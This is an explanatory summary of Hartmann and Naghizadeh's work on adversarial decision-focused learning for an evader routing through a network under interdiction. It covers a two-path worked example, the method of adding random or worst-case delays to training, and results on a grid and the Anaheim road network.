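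The evader can train its predictor to minimize either the error in the predicted costs (ordinary training) or the extra cost of the paths it chooses using those predictions (decision-focused training). Decision-focused training uses a simple predictor's limited capacity to reduce the errors that affect the choice of path, but it can fail when the interdictor adds delays.

Hartmann and Naghizadeh show why with two paths and a single observed number, w. Path 1 costs 2w more than path 2, so path 1 is cheaper when w is negative and path 2 is cheaper when w is positive. Suppose training produces a model that predicts a difference of only 1.2w. This model still always identifies the cheaper path, so the evader makes no bad decisions on the training data and decision-focused training does not penalize the error.

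The interdictor now adds a visible delay of 3 to the lower-cost path. At w = 2, path 2 costs 4 less than path 1 before the delay and still costs 1 less after it. The model predicts a difference of only 2.4 before the delay, so the evader switches to path 1 and incurs an extra cost of 1. The same mistake occurs whenever w is between 1.5 and 2.5, or between −2.5 and −1.5. With delays, the evader needs to know how much the path costs differ, as well as which path costs less, to choose correctly.

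The remedy is to add delays to the training examples. The faulty model then makes wrong choices during training, and only a model that predicts a difference of exactly 2w makes none. That model can still be wrong about both costs by the same amount, since this doesn't affect the choice. Hartmann and Naghizadeh call the method adversarial decision-focused learning and test two versions. One places the delays at random, and the other places them where they would most harm an evader who knew the true costs, which requires solving an NP-hard problem for every training scenario.

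### Results on grids and a road network

Hartmann and Naghizadeh tested the methods on a 5 × 5 grid with 40 arcs and 70 possible paths, and on the road network of Anaheim, California, which has 416 nodes and 914 arcs. The interdictor could delay five arcs. For both networks, they generated artificial costs from the observed features using a polynomial. A higher-degree polynomial made the costs harder for the predictor to fit. The predictor was a linear model on the grid and a small neural network on the roads. They ran five simulations for each setting.

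They measured how far the cost of the evader's path exceeded that of the best path available under the same delays, as a percentage of the best path's cost. The table shows the average excess minus the average under ordinary training, in percentage points, when the interdictor added delays. Negative numbers mean that the evader did better than with ordinary training.

| Network | Decision-focused, no delays in training | Random delays in training | Worst-case delays in training |
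|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, degree 8 | +13 | −3 | −6 |
| Roads, degree 10 | more than +5 | more than +5 | more than +5 |
| Roads, degree 12 | −100 | −110 | −150 |

The results on the degree-8 grid match the two-path example. Without an interdictor, every decision-focused method beat ordinary training in all the simulations. Once the interdictor added delays, decision-focused training without delays became the worst of the four methods, and training with delays restored the advantage. At degree 3, where the predictor could fit the costs well, all the methods had similar averages, but the results of decision-focused training without delays varied by more than 5 percentage points between simulations, compared with about 1 point for ordinary training.

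The road results fit the explanation less well. At degree 10, ordinary training beat all three decision-focused methods under interdiction, so adding delays to the training data did not solve the problem. At degree 12, decision-focused training did far better than ordinary training, even without delays in its data. The reported differences imply average excess costs of roughly 180 per cent for ordinary training and, for decision-focused training, 80 per cent without delays, 70 per cent with random delays and 30 per cent with worst-case delays. It is hard to say which pattern a real smuggler should expect, because the experiments used artificial costs and only five simulations per setting.

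Random delays probably helped less on the road network because they rarely hit the arcs that mattered. Each of the 500 training examples had three random scenarios with five delays each, so an average arc was delayed about 188 times on the grid but only about 8 times on the road network. Hartmann and Naghizadeh therefore recommend random delays as the default, since they take little computation to generate, and worst-case delays when the network is large compared with the interdictor's budget.
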